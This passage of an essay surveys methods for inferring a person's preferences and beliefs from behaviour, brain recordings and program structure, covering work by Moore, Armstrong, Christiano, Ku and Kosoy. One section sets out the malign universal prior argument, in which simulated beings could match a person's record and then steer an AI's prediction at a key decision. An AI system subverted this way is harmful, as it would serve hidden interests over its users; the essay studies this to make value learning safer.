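P(λ₁ | h) / P(λ₂ | h) = [P(h | λ₁) / P(h | λ₂)] × [P(λ₁) / P(λ₂)]

If the programs are equivalent, the first ratio on the right is always 1, so their relative probability stays at its prior value whatever the person does and whatever experiments the AI runs.

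### Machines with the same behaviour

Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, worked out what an experimenter can learn about a machine by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to a new state, and the machine's current state determines its output. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* explains that Moore defines two states as indistinguishable if every experiment gives the same outcome starting from either of them.

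If we merge all the indistinguishable states, we get a smaller machine with the same behaviour. An experimenter can therefore hope to discover the smallest machine that produces the behaviour, but not whether the real one is larger. There is no reason to expect that evolution gave people the smallest possible brains. If the commuter's brain keeps a running count of red cars that never affects anything he does, no experiment on his behaviour will reveal it.

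Moore also proved that no experiment can identify a machine if there is no limit on how many states the machine might have. For any experiment, some other machine would have given the same results, because a large enough machine can count the inputs and start behaving differently once the experiment is over. For example, the commuter's program might include an instruction to take the bridge on his ten-thousandth working day.

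Another of Moore's theorems concerns the order of the tests. He proved that there is a machine in which any two states can be told apart, yet no experiment can determine which state it started in. Here is a machine of this kind with four states:

| State | What it shows | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

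Suppose the machine starts in state 1. Input 0 rules out state 2, because a machine that started there would now show 0 instead of 1. But input 0 also sends states 1 and 3 to the same state, so no later test can show which of them the machine started in. Input 1 rules out state 3 but merges states 1 and 2 in the same way. The experimenter needs both tests to identify the starting state, but can run only one of them on it.

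In many situations, asking people a question changes how they behave later. If the AI asks a smoker whether she would take a drug that removes the craving, she learns that the drug exists, and the AI can no longer find out what she would have done without knowing. Armstrong and Mindermann avoided this difficulty by giving the AI the person's complete policy, but once a real observer has asked one question, it can't find out how the person would have answered a different one first.

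### A lookup table and a calculation

Psychologists in the 1970s disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or something like written descriptions. Anderson (1978), in *Arguments concerning representations for mental imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not settle this. A theory of the mind has to specify both a representation and the processes that work on it, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

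The argument shows how to build the rival theory. Suppose that f translates pictures into descriptions without losing any information, and that T is a step in the first theory, such as rotating a picture. The second theory stores descriptions and replaces T with f∘T∘f⁻¹, which translates a description back into a picture, applies T, and translates the result into a description. If it replaces every step this way, the two theories always produce the same answers.

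A calculation and a lookup table show the same trade-off in a simpler form. A shop sells apples at 35 cents each. One assistant multiplies the number of apples by 35. Another has memorized the price of every order from 1 to 20 apples. They give the same answers as long as nobody buys more than 20. The first assistant stores one number but has to multiply for each order, while the second stores twenty numbers and only has to recall the right one.

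Different programs in the brain can produce the same choices. Suppose a restaurant has 20 dishes and offers a regular customer two of them each day. Her brain might store one number for each dish and choose the dish with the higher number. It might instead store which dish to choose from each of the 190 possible pairs. If those stored choices match the ones the numbers would produce, her behaviour is the same, but only the first brain contains anything that looks like how much she likes the lasagne. If an AI infers 20 values from her choices, those values accurately summarise what she does, but they don't yet show whether her brain stores them.

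Critics such as Zenon Pylyshyn soon pointed out a weakness in Anderson's recipe. Translating back and forth takes time, so the rival theory may predict that people respond much more slowly than they do. Anderson accepted that evidence from the brain itself might settle the question. Response times and evidence from the brain both provide information that a record of choices does not.

### Programs written by a language model

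Until recently, an AI could consider many possible programs for a person's behaviour only if a researcher wrote them. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write them instead. Many everyday actions follow scripts, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. A short program can describe a script directly, so the paper's method, ROTE, doesn't try to infer rewards or goals.

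ROTE shows the language model what someone has done so far and prompts it for a short Python program that would do the same, repeating this until it has 30 candidates. The prior for each candidate is the probability that the language model would write that program. To calculate the likelihood, ROTE runs the program on each past situation, gives probability 1 − ε to the action the program picks, and divides ε equally among the others. If there are six actions and ε is 0.1, each correct prediction multiplies the likelihood by 0.9 and each wrong one by 0.02. A program that gets 18 of 20 actions right then has about 91,000 times the likelihood of one that gets 15 right. ROTE replaces programs that get almost everything wrong and predicts the next action by a weighted vote of the rest.

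Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a small grid world where a player can walk around walls and carry coloured blocks. Ten people each played ten scripts, such as patrolling the grid clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of a player's moves and predicted the next five. When ROTE had to predict several steps ahead, its best version got 33 percent of the human players' moves right. Asking a language model directly for the next move got at most 18 percent right, barely better than picking one of the six actions at random. When predicting only the players' next move, ROTE was about as accurate as the human predictors.

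The comparison with people is complicated because the human predictors saw three other examples of play before they started and ROTE did not. ROTE did better than they did on repetitive tasks, but they did much better when the player had a goal, such as collecting blocks. The players had also been asked to follow scripts, which gave a method that looks for scripts an advantage it might not have with everyday behaviour.

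After watching a computer-controlled player for 20 steps, ROTE used the programs it had inferred to predict the player's moves on a different grid, without further learning. Its predictions were less accurate than on the first grid, but still better than every other method's. A record of moves couldn't have been reused like this, so the programs had captured something about how the player responded to walls and blocks.

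A program that predicts a player's choices does not necessarily capture how the player works. In a simulated household, ROTE used short Python programs to predict which of 19 tools a robot assistant would use next. It was right about 54 percent of the time, while the best result from asking a language model directly was 33 percent. But a large language model was controlling the robot, and nobody thinks that such a model works by running a page of Python. If ROTE predicts the commuter equally well, that is no better evidence that his brain runs the code.

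ROTE's instructions also tell the language model to assume that the player follows fixed rules, even when the player is really planning. One computer-controlled player planned its path around the grid to avoid a penalty for touching blocks, and ROTE described planners like this one with rules too. In an optional first step, the language model summarizes the behaviour in words, and there it described a patrolling player as exploring at random. Jha and colleagues say that their work is only about predicting actions, and that future work still has to test whether the programs resemble the way people think about one another. They also suggest that if a belief is just a disposition to act, then inferring such a program amounts to inferring beliefs. On that view, though, the customer with 20 stored values and the customer with 190 stored answers believe and want the same things, so there is no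 further question about what is in her head.

### What behaviour reveals about beliefs

The commuter's planning program needs a model of the roads. When the river road closes, thousands of other drivers will head for the bridge, and he may expect a traffic jam there. Or he may think the radio is wrong. Either belief could lead him to drive towards the river even though he plans carefully every morning, and the AI would wrongly conclude that he acts from habit.

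In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much an observer can learn about an agent's causal model of the world from its behaviour. They wrote about AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any agent that uses such a model to choose what it expects to be best. They generously assumed that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve and sees the results of every option in familiar conditions, and that the agent's beliefs about those conditions are correct.

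In their main example, an agent picks one of two treatments for each patient. Blood pressure also affects recovery. The patients are of five hidden types, all equally common, and 40 percent of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Now a second drug puts everybody's blood pressure at that level. The table shows how many patients the agent expects to recover under two different models of the disease:

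| | Ordinary patients, either model | With the second drug, first model | With the second drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The models agree about everything the observer has seen, so the agent gives ordinary patients treatment 1 under both. With the second drug, it chooses treatment 1 under the first model and treatment 0 under the second.

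Among the 40 percent of patients whose blood pressure is already at the new level, everyone recovers with treatment 1 and half recover with treatment 0. Nobody has seen the other 60 percent at that level, so the agent might believe anything about them. It must therefore expect between 40 and 100 percent of all patients to recover with treatment 1, and between 20 and 80 percent with treatment 0. The agent could think treatment 1 is better by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40.

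If 90 percent of patients had already been at the new level, with the same recovery rates among them, the agent would expect at least 90 percent to recover with treatment 1 and at most 55 percent with treatment 0. The observer could be sure that the agent would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues give a general formula for deciding when an observer can rule out an option. They prove that it is exact, meaning that whenever it can't rule out an option, some model fits all the behaviour and makes that option the best. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range further, just as a second environment helped to identify the smoker's rewards.

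They also prove two stronger limits. If the agent learns that something about the world has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any option, no matter how much behaviour there is to study. And some beliefs never show in behaviour, such as what the agent thinks would have happened to this same patient if she had belonged to a different social group. The range of answers that fit the data always includes "no difference" and is as wide as the whole scale of outcomes. The smoker's belief about how her life would have gone if she had never started is of the same kind, and it probably affects whether she regrets smoking.

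Weaker assumptions give looser limits. If the agent's beliefs about familiar conditions may be slightly off, treatment 1 could look worse than treatment 0 by up to 55 points instead of 40. If the agent pursues its own idea of health, and the observer knows only that patients who recover count as healthy by that idea at least 90 percent of the time, the limit is 64 points. If the observer doesn't know how the agent's goal relates to recovery, they can't infer anything from the data about what the agent will do. An AI trying to find out what a person wants is close to this last situation.

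### The shortest program that fits a person

An AI with unlimited computing power wouldn't need a language model to suggest programs, because it could consider all of them and favour the short ones. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, used this idea to define a person mathematically. A person sits in a room with a computer, and someone records everything that appears on the screen and everything the person types. The person is then defined as the simplest program that fits the record. Christiano wanted to use the program to deliberate on people's behalf.

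The definition is attractive because it is exact, even though nobody can carry out the search. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to defining a number as the count of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to write down but practically impossible to compute. The essay also objects that every model of a brain will be wrong in some way, so we have to ask what the model should be useful for. Christiano thought the proposal was the first exact specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

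There is good reason to expect such a program to predict well. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes a guarantee for the *universal prior*, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s and which weights programs by their length. If some program generates a sequence, a predictor that uses this prior makes only a limited number of mistakes, and the limit depends on how complex the sequence is. The guarantee covers only predictions, so the programs with the most weight may work differently from whatever produced the data.

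In *Hazards for formal specifications*, published four months before his proposal, Christiano (2011) explained why this could be a serious problem. The simplest program that fits a person's behaviour may be one that simulates the whole universe. A human brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so a direct description of one would be very long, while the laws of physics may take little space to write down. If the universe is deterministic and began in a simple state, a program could simulate all of it and then pick out the room where the person is typing. Specifying a place and time in the observable universe takes only about 800 bits, even at the smallest scale that physicists use. The whole program could therefore easily be shorter than a direct description of the person's brain.

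That program would reproduce the record perfectly, but we would have learned nothing about the person in particular. It would also be hard to use for predicting how she would answer a question that nobody asked her. We would have to change what appears on her screen, and a simulation of the universe has no input for a new question. We would have to specify which atoms to move, which requires knowing where the person ends and the room begins.

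The second hazard, which Mark Xu describes in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, is that intelligent beings inside the program may interfere with its output. Many short programs simulate universes, and such beings may evolve in some of them. If they realized that someone was using short programs to make an important decision, they could make their universe output the person's record correctly up to the decision, and then output whatever suited them. Until the end of the record, the output would be identical to that of an accurate model of the person. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a case much like Christiano's, in which people use the universal prior to predict what someone will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room.

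Whether this could happen is disputed. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program couldn't calculate what someone using it would conclude. The objection may be weaker than it seems, because they might only need a rough idea. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes its author's earlier view that no attack was involved. On that view, if the universal prior gives a high probability to our being in a simulation that someone will interfere with, perhaps we should expect interference too. The author has since become somewhat more sympathetic to Christiano's side.

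Nobody can run a search like this, and a method that considers 30 short Python programs will not find one that simulates a civilization. A penalty for long running times would also count heavily against programs that simulate a universe to predict one typist. Christiano thought such changes might solve particular hazards, but not all of them in general. At least the first hazard can also arise in everyday cases. A program that predicts the commuter by modelling the city's traffic, his employer's timetable and his phone may predict him very well while containing very little about him.

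### How long a choice takes

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) showed that how long people take to choose can reveal preferences that their choices alone don't.

Suppose a woman picks tea over coffee on 60 percent of mornings. The softmax rule implies that she likes tea better, but only because it assumes that random influences are equally likely to favour either drink. If tea appeals to her more by 1 point on those mornings, and coffee appeals to her more by 3 points on the other 40 percent, then coffee is ahead by 0.6 points on average, although she chooses it less often.

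Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that people choose faster when the gap between the options is larger, as they usually do in experiments. They prove that the average gap must favour tea or be even if, within every time limit, a person makes at least as many tea choices as coffee choices. Each coffee choice can then be paired with a tea choice that was at least as fast, so the gap in favour of tea was at least as large as the gap in favour of coffee in every pair. This holds whatever the random influences are like. The woman above fails the test because her fastest choices are all for coffee. The test therefore gives no answer about her preference, which the softmax rule gets wrong.

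With a more detailed model of how people decide, response times can also reveal how strong a preference is. In the *drift-diffusion model*, evidence for one option or the other builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold. Let v be the average speed at which evidence for A builds up, which depends on how much better A is, and let a be the height of the threshold, which measures how cautious the person is. If the fluctuations have a standard size and the person starts halfway between the options, then

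P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)) and average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The choice frequencies depend only on the product av. A person with a strong preference (v = 1, a = 1) chooses A 88 percent of the time, and so does a more cautious person with a weaker preference (v = 0.5, a = 2). The AI can't tell them apart from their choices alone, but it can from their response times, because the first person takes 0.76 seconds on average and the second takes 3.05.

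Response times are most useful when a preference is strong. If a is 1, a person with v = 5 chooses A 99.995 percent of the time, and a person with v = 10 practically always does. An AI would need tens of thousands of choices to tell them apart by choices alone, but the first person takes 0.2 seconds on average, twice as long as the second. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) used response times to improve how AI developers learn reward functions from people's comparisons. They proved that, for simple reward functions, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times makes it grow much more slowly.

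Response times don't determine the scale of a preference, though. If we double the fluctuations, the speed and the threshold together, the choices and response times stay the same, so the AI still can't compare the strength of the smoker's wishes with her flatmate's.

Response time can also depend on things other than the strength of a preference. A person may be slow because the menu is hard to read. Habits are a more serious problem because they are fast. A commuter turns left at the end of his street without hesitating, and a smoker reaches for the packet even faster at the smell of coffee. An AI that applied the drift-diffusion model to either person would infer a very strong preference, but the quick response might instead be evidence that he made no comparison.

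Response times don't rule out all equivalent programs either. If we count timing as part of behaviour, the assistant who memorized the prices may no longer be equivalent to the one who multiplies, because multiplying takes longer for some orders than for others. But a lookup table that pauses for the right length of time before each answer would still be equivalent to multiplying. Such a program is possible, though it is hard to see why a brain would run it.

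### Matching inferred beliefs to brain activity

Brain recordings can separate programs that produce the same choices and times, but it is hard to know what to look for among thousands of neurons. Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, proposed using behaviour to find out. Their method, *inverse rational control*, assumes that an animal does what is best according to its own model of the task, which may be wrong. The method searches for the model and the reward function that make the animal's actions most probable. Researchers then use these to calculate what the animal should have believed at each moment, and look for those beliefs in the recordings.

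They suggest three checks. The inferred belief should be readable from the neural activity. The activity should change over time the way the belief should change under the animal's model. And the animal's next action should depend on the part of the activity that carries the belief. The second and third checks matter because a quantity can be readable from the brain without the brain using it. The commuter's count of red cars would pass the first check if we looked for it, but would fail the third.

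They tested the method on simulated animals with artificial neural networks for brains. The animals foraged for food they couldn't see directly, using a mistaken model of when it would be there. The method recovered the mistaken model and the rewards, and found the beliefs in the networks' activity. The animals acted rationally on their own beliefs, as the method assumes, so the test shows that the method can work when its assumptions are true.

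In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) looked for an inferred belief in real brains. Mice had to report whether a striped pattern had appeared on the left or right of a screen. The pattern appeared on one side 80 percent of the time for a while, then the more likely side switched without warning. The mice learned to expect the more likely side, which helped them when the pattern was faint.

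At least two programs could produce such an expectation. One calculates the exact probability from where the patterns have appeared, and another keeps a running average of the mouse's own recent choices. The researchers found that the running average fitted the mice's behaviour better. They could also read the mice's expectation from activity in at least 20 to 30 percent of the brain regions they recorded, from areas that handle the early stages of vision to areas that control movement. This spread counts against programs in which the expectation enters only at the final decision.

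The same approach could in principle help with the student who hands in her papers late. If researchers could read her expected finishing date from her brain, they could tell whether she misjudges when she will finish or prefers to be late, without first correcting any false belief. They would have to identify the brain signal for this expectation in other tasks, where they already knew what she expected, and then assume it means the same thing when she is planning a paper. Nobody can yet do this for a belief as complicated as a plan for the next month.

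Recordings like these help most with beliefs, because an experimenter can control what is true and check whether a signal changes with it. Signals of what someone wants are harder to calibrate. If researchers found a signal in the smoker's brain that rises before every cigarette and makes her reach for the packet, it would pass all three checks as a cause of her smoking, but it could be either a desire to smoke or the craving she wishes she didn't have.

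## Finding preferences inside a known program

Suppose neuroscientists gave the AI the complete program that the smoker's brain runs, instead of just a recording of a signal that rises before every cigarette. The AI could pause the program at any step, change a number and run it again. It would no longer have to guess whether she plans or acts from habit, but it would still have to work out which parts of the program, if any, are her preferences.

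### A program without labels

Stuart Armstrong, who proved the impossibility theorem with Mindermann, distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. An observer with *black-box* knowledge can predict what the agent does in every situation. An observer with *white-box* knowledge also knows the agent's algorithm, including which parts feed into which. An observer with *structured white-box* knowledge knows what the parts mean as well, for example that one holds beliefs and another holds preferences. Without the meanings, the algorithm is like software with random letters for variable names. A programmer could follow each step without realizing that "xqv" was the customer's bank balance.

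People have a mixture of these kinds of knowledge about one another. We see what others do and guess what causes it. For example, we guess that someone who freezes on a stage is probably afraid.

Armstrong argues that favouring simple explanations helps an observer get from behaviour to an algorithm, but not from the algorithm to the labels. A toy version of the commuter's brain shows why. Neuron R fires when the radio reports that the river road is closed. Neuron L has fired steadily for years. He takes the river road whenever L is firing and R isn't. At least two sets of labels fit:

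| | Usual labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| R is firing | He believes the river road is closed | He dislikes the river road |
| L is firing | He likes the river road | He believes the river road is open |

With the usual labels, he takes the river road if he likes it and doesn't believe it is closed. With the swapped labels, he takes it if he believes it is open and doesn't dislike it. Both sets of labels fit the same wiring and behaviour, and neither is simpler. But an AI that used the swapped labels would conclude that radio bulletins spoil his enjoyment of the river, and might turn off the radio.

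Armstrong proposes adding *structural assumptions* about what beliefs and preferences are like. One is that observations change preferences more slowly than they change beliefs. R changes with the news while L stays the same for years, so this assumption alone rules out the swapped labels. Other assumptions could be specific to people, for example that a sudden change in preferences usually comes with a personal crisis, or that a red face and shouting mean anger. These are normative assumptions, extended to cover beliefs as well as preferences. Someone has to supply them, because studying the brain more closely only gives the AI more detail about the mechanism.

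Nobody knows how many such assumptions an algorithm would need to sort a human brain into sensible parts. Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a few are enough, and a pessimistic one in which beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even a large collection of examples doesn't separate them.

One reader objected that dividing a program into parts usually makes it shorter, so favouring simplicity might identify the preferences after all. For example, ice hockey teams switch ends after the first period. A description that separates what each team wants from how it plays then needs changes only to the first part, while one that mixes them has to be completely rewritten. Armstrong replied that the division that shortens a program most is unlikely to be the one that separates preferences from everything else. The hockey example is persuasive for goals that change while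 skills stay the same, but it is less clear that it helps with the smoker, whose craving changes both what she seems to want and how well she plans.

### Preferences that no part computes

The program may have no part that we could label as the agent's preferences. Suppose it has parameters a, b, c and d, and an observer can calculate the preferences from them with some function f. If the program never calculates f, the preferences are the observer's summary, and looking for a "preference module" is a mistake.

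The restaurant customer whose brain stores 190 answers instead of 20 values chooses dishes without using a value for each one. A programmer could also write a program that calculates the 20 values, deletes them and then looks up the choice in the table of 190 answers. This program contains something that looks exactly like a preference, but the customer would choose the same dishes without that calculation.

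Armstrong accepts that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, and that people interpret one another in the same way. Preferences are still real, just as a football team has an average height even though no player calculates it. But the observer has to supply the function f, and two observers who supply different functions may find different preferences in the same brain. Anyone proposing a method for extracting preferences must therefore either restrict it to programs that contain a preference module or state which function it uses and why.

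### Scanning for a reward function

Armstrong's example of an extraction rule follows the first approach. The rule searches an agent's code for a reward module, which takes a history and returns a number, and a planner module, which takes the reward module and a history and returns an action. It also looks for a guarantee that the agent chooses every action by running the planner module on the reward module. If it finds all of this, it returns the reward function. Otherwise it returns a reward function that is always zero.

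The scan can be short even if the reward function is enormous. An instruction to copy out the recipe on page 90 is the same length whether the recipe takes three lines or thirty pages. Armstrong uses this example to answer the worry that a normative assumption would have to be as complicated as the human values it picks out.

No scan of this kind can work on every program. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Suppose an agent begins a long calculation and will ignore its reward module if the calculation ever finishes. To check the guarantee, the scan would have to determine whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. A programmer can also disguise the modules. The scan can still be right about many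 plainly written programs, because it can return zero whenever its check is inconclusive.

Even a successful scan can mislead, because it checks the modules' inputs and outputs but not how the planner uses the numbers. The route planner in Google Maps adds up penalties and picks the route with the smallest total. The scan would return the penalties as the reward function, and an AI that maximized them would send drivers on the longest and most unpleasant routes it could find. Checking that the planner prefers higher numbers would fix this case, but it would require one more assumption.

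The scan would return zero on a human brain, as Armstrong says, because neurons aren't arranged in this form. The zero would mean only that the scan had found nothing, but an AI that took it literally would conclude that the smoker is indifferent to everything. Armstrong hopes for a more complicated scan that only has to work on human brains. Its designers could build in assumptions about how people work, since its answers for other programs wouldn't matter. Nobody has written such a scan, and the example shows only that one might be much shorter than a description of what people want.

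### Translating a brain into a decision-maker

June Ku's proposal, MetaEthical.AI, considers every way of translating brain states into beliefs and preferences and picks the best translation, rather than looking for a ready-made module. Ku published it first as computer code and then as an outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019).

The AI begins with a causal model of the brain. The model gives the brain's next state, or the probability of each next state, and shows what would happen if something outside the brain forced part of it to change. The AI then considers possible *decision algorithms*. A decision algorithm has states made up of things like degrees of belief and preferences, and rules for how these change and lead to decisions.

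An *implementation function*, f, connects the two by translating each brain state into a decision state. Ku requires it to pass a test. Let T be the step that takes the brain from one state to the next, and D the corresponding step of the decision algorithm. Leaving out chance and new inputs, the test for a brain state b is

f(T(b)) = D(f(b))

The AI can let the brain take a step and then translate the resulting state into a state of the algorithm, or translate first and then let the algorithm take a step. Both orders must give the same result.

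This test can distinguish the two restaurant customers if the AI also considers forced changes to their brains. If a customer stores a value for each of the 20 dishes, lowering the value for lasagne can affect her choice in any of the 19 pairs that include it. If she instead stores an answer for each of the 190 pairs, changing one answer affects only that pair. The 20 values may then no longer reproduce her choices, in which case the translation that gave her those values fails.

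Many translations still pass, so Ku adds criteria for choosing among them. A translation that sends every brain state to the same decision state passes trivially, because both routes always end in that state. Ku therefore asks for an *ambitious* algorithm, one that explains as much of the brain as possible. A translation that gives every brain state its own decision state also passes, but the algorithm then only relabels the brain's states. Ku excludes it by asking for *compression*, meaning that the algorithm should describe how the brain changes in far fewer bits than a list of all the changes would need.

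The commuter's swapped labels pass the test and compress his brain as well as the usual ones. To exclude them, Ku relies on *charity*, the philosophers' term for interpreting people as reasonable where possible. The algorithm's beliefs should fit with one another and with its picture of what causes what, and its decisions should serve its preferences. Under the swapped labels, when the commuter hears that the road has closed, he still believes it is open but suddenly dislikes it. If his brain also represents the fact that bulletins usually report real closures, his beliefs don't fit together. Charity also counts against a translation in which someone always chooses what he likes least.

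Charity is a normative assumption that favours the more rational of the translations that fit, without requiring people to be perfectly rational. One translation may make the smoker slightly more reasonable but compress her brain slightly less, and no fact in the causal model determines how much compression to give up for the extra rationality.

Ku's decision algorithms also include *higher-order* utility functions, which concern what to value and how to decide rather than what to do. A single reward function can't represent these. The best translation of the smoker's brain might contain both a preference for cigarettes and a higher-order preference to lose that preference. Her regret would then reflect the higher-order preference rather than count as evidence against the preference for cigarettes. The translation can include both preferences only if her brain has states that play both roles.

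Nobody could carry out this search. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult brains in it. A toy brain of three neurons, each on or off, has 8 states, and there are 65,536 ways to translate these into four decision states. For 30 neurons, the number of translations has about 650 million digits, and a human brain has tens of billions of neurons. The search also uses Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed at all, and Ku suggests replacing it with an approximation.

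The code is meant to define the goal exactly, so that people could judge practical approximations against it. The definition itself is hard to check, because code written for an infinitely powerful computer is difficult to test on a real one. At one stage, Ku reported automated tests for about 42 percent of the procedures, generally the easier ones.

### Finding the person in the universe

Ku's AI receives a brain that someone has already picked out, but in Vanessa Kosoy's proposal the AI must also find the person. Kosoy originally called the proposal PreDCA, for precursor detection, classification and assistance, and has since renamed it twice.

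Kosoy starts from a problem with agents that describe the world in terms of their own observations, which she explained to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. If someone throws a towel over such an agent's camera, all its pixels turn black. The agent might then take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever its pixels are all black. This hypothesis is barely more complicated than ordinary physics when it is described in terms of pixels. Describing it in terms of particles would be extremely complicated, because the laws would have to mention one particular camera.

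Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* therefore describes the universe from the outside, with the agent as one part of it. An "infra-Bayesian" agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the action with the best worst case across the set. "Physicalism" here means that the agent's hypotheses cover both the physical world and the results of computations, and the agent asks which computations the physical world carries out.

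A program counts as running if something in the physical world would be different had its result been different. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses the example of 7 × 9. If nobody had ever worked it out, typed it into a calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid, nothing in the physical world would depend on the answer, and the computation would not be running anywhere. Likewise, the universe runs the smoker's program if events would have gone differently had the program produced different actions. Kosoy and Appel call the operation that turns beliefs about physics and mathematics into beliefs about which programs are running the *bridge transform*.

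The AI then looks for its *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. The smoker may be a precursor if she had the household AI installed, but its engineers may be too. According to *PreDCA*, an overview of the proposal, the AI narrows the list by looking for a precursor that was close to it in the chain of cause and effect when it started. Someone with her hands on the keyboard is closer than someone in the next room. The user's skill at achieving goals should also be in the human range. This is meant to exclude superintelligent beings that might try to manipulate a search through short programs, as in Christiano's worry about the universal prior.

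The AI serves the user as she was before it started, so it can't make its task easier by changing what she wants. But it therefore has to work out what kind of person she was from the traces she left, such as photographs and purchases. One reader pointed out that someone could destroy or fake these traces.

Infinitely many programs could have produced the user's behaviour, and the AI picks the one that looks most like an agent with a goal. To do this, it scores possible utility functions. In simpler notation, the overview's formula for the probability of each one is

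P(U | π) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / F(U)

Here U is a possible utility function and π is the policy that the person's program follows. F(U) is the probability that a policy drawn at random would do at least as well as π, judged by how much utility the world would have if the person followed the random policy instead. K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the utility function. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the formula into a score in bits:

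score = log₂(1 / probability that a random policy does at least as well) − K(U)

A utility function scores high if it is simple and if few random policies would serve it as well as the agent does. Each extra bit of score doubles its probability relative to the others.

### Ten lunches

A man eats at a canteen on ten days and chooses between a vegetarian dish and a meat dish each time. He takes the vegetarian dish every day except the seventh. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies, and we can start by treating them as equally likely.

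| Utility function | Bits to describe it | Policies that do at least as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers vegetarian dishes | 3 | 11 | 3.5 |
| Wants exactly the ten dishes he took, listed one by one | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Prefers vegetarian dishes, except on day seven | 8.3 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Doesn't care | 1 | 1,024 | −1 |
| Prefers meat dishes | 3 | 1,023 | −3 |

The description lengths are only illustrative. In the first row, one policy takes the vegetarian dish ten times and ten policies take it nine times, so 11 of the 1,024 policies do at least as well as the man's. His success scores log₂(1,024/11), or about 6.5 bits, and subtracting the description length of 3 bits leaves 3.5. The utility function copied from his behaviour fits perfectly, which scores 10 bits, but it takes about 10 bits to write down. The reversed utility function is as simple as the first, but nearly every policy would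 do at least as well on it as his does.

By this measure, the most likely explanation is that he prefers vegetarian dishes and made one mistake. It is about 12 times as probable as the explanation with the copied utility function and 93 times as probable as the one with the reversed utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations all score lower than it does.

But the copied function scores zero because it lists his choices separately. The third row describes the same ten choices more briefly, as a rule with an exception, and scores only about 2 bits less than the winner. It needs extra bits for the word "except" (I have allowed 2) and for the day of the exception. More data would barely widen the gap. If he took the vegetarian dish on 90 of 100 days, with no pattern to the exceptions, the simple preference would score about 53 bits, and the preference with a list of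 exceptions about 51.

Exceptions that follow a pattern are worse for the method, because they take fewer bits to describe. The woman who always eats fruit at noon and cake at night wants fruit every time, but over ten meals a preference for fruit matches only five of her choices. Of the 1,024 policies, 638 do at least as well, and the preference's score is −2.3. A preference for fruit at noon and cake at night matches all ten choices, and if it takes 6 bits to describe, it scores 4. The AI would conclude that she wants the cake. The method can classify occasional slips as mistakes, but it treats a regular mistake as a preference, as it would the smoker's habit.

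Her full policy covers much more than ten meals. Suppose she would also pay, every afternoon, to have the cake taken away before evening. A preference for fruit, unlike a taste for cake at night, explains these payments. But a utility function can also include a liking for having cake taken away. If all random policies are equally likely, the penalty for the few bits needed to add this liking is smaller than the AI's gain from matching a long series of payments.

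Kosoy's formula depends only on the agent's policy, not on how the program is organized inside, unlike Armstrong's scan and Ku's translations. The known program helps mainly to locate the agent and to predict what it would do in situations that never arose. Kosoy hopes to widen what counts as a policy. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she suspects that a more developed version would treat some of a person's inner life as inputs and outputs, as if the person were using a computer inside their own head. The smoker's thought that she must stop would then be part of the behaviour that a utility function has to explain.

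### Which policies to compare her with

The results for the lunches depended on treating all 1,024 policies as equally likely. A reader of the overview pointed out that, over a lifetime of choices, this assumption would lead the AI to conclude that the smoker wants to do whatever she does. Suppose her brain takes a trillion bits to describe and her policy covers a quadrillion yes-or-no choices. (The policy covers situations that never arise, so the number can be as large as we like.) A utility function that rewards acting exactly as her brain would act takes about a trillion bits to describe, but gains a quadrillion bits for matching her policy.

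Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior over policies instead, which makes policies with shorter programs more likely. If her brain is the shortest program for her policy, a random policy matches hers with probability of about one in 2 to the power of a trillion. The copied utility function then gains about a trillion bits and loses about a trillion, which leaves roughly zero. This is why Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's view that behaviour alone can't justify attributing a utility function. She expects contrived utility functions like this one to fail her test.

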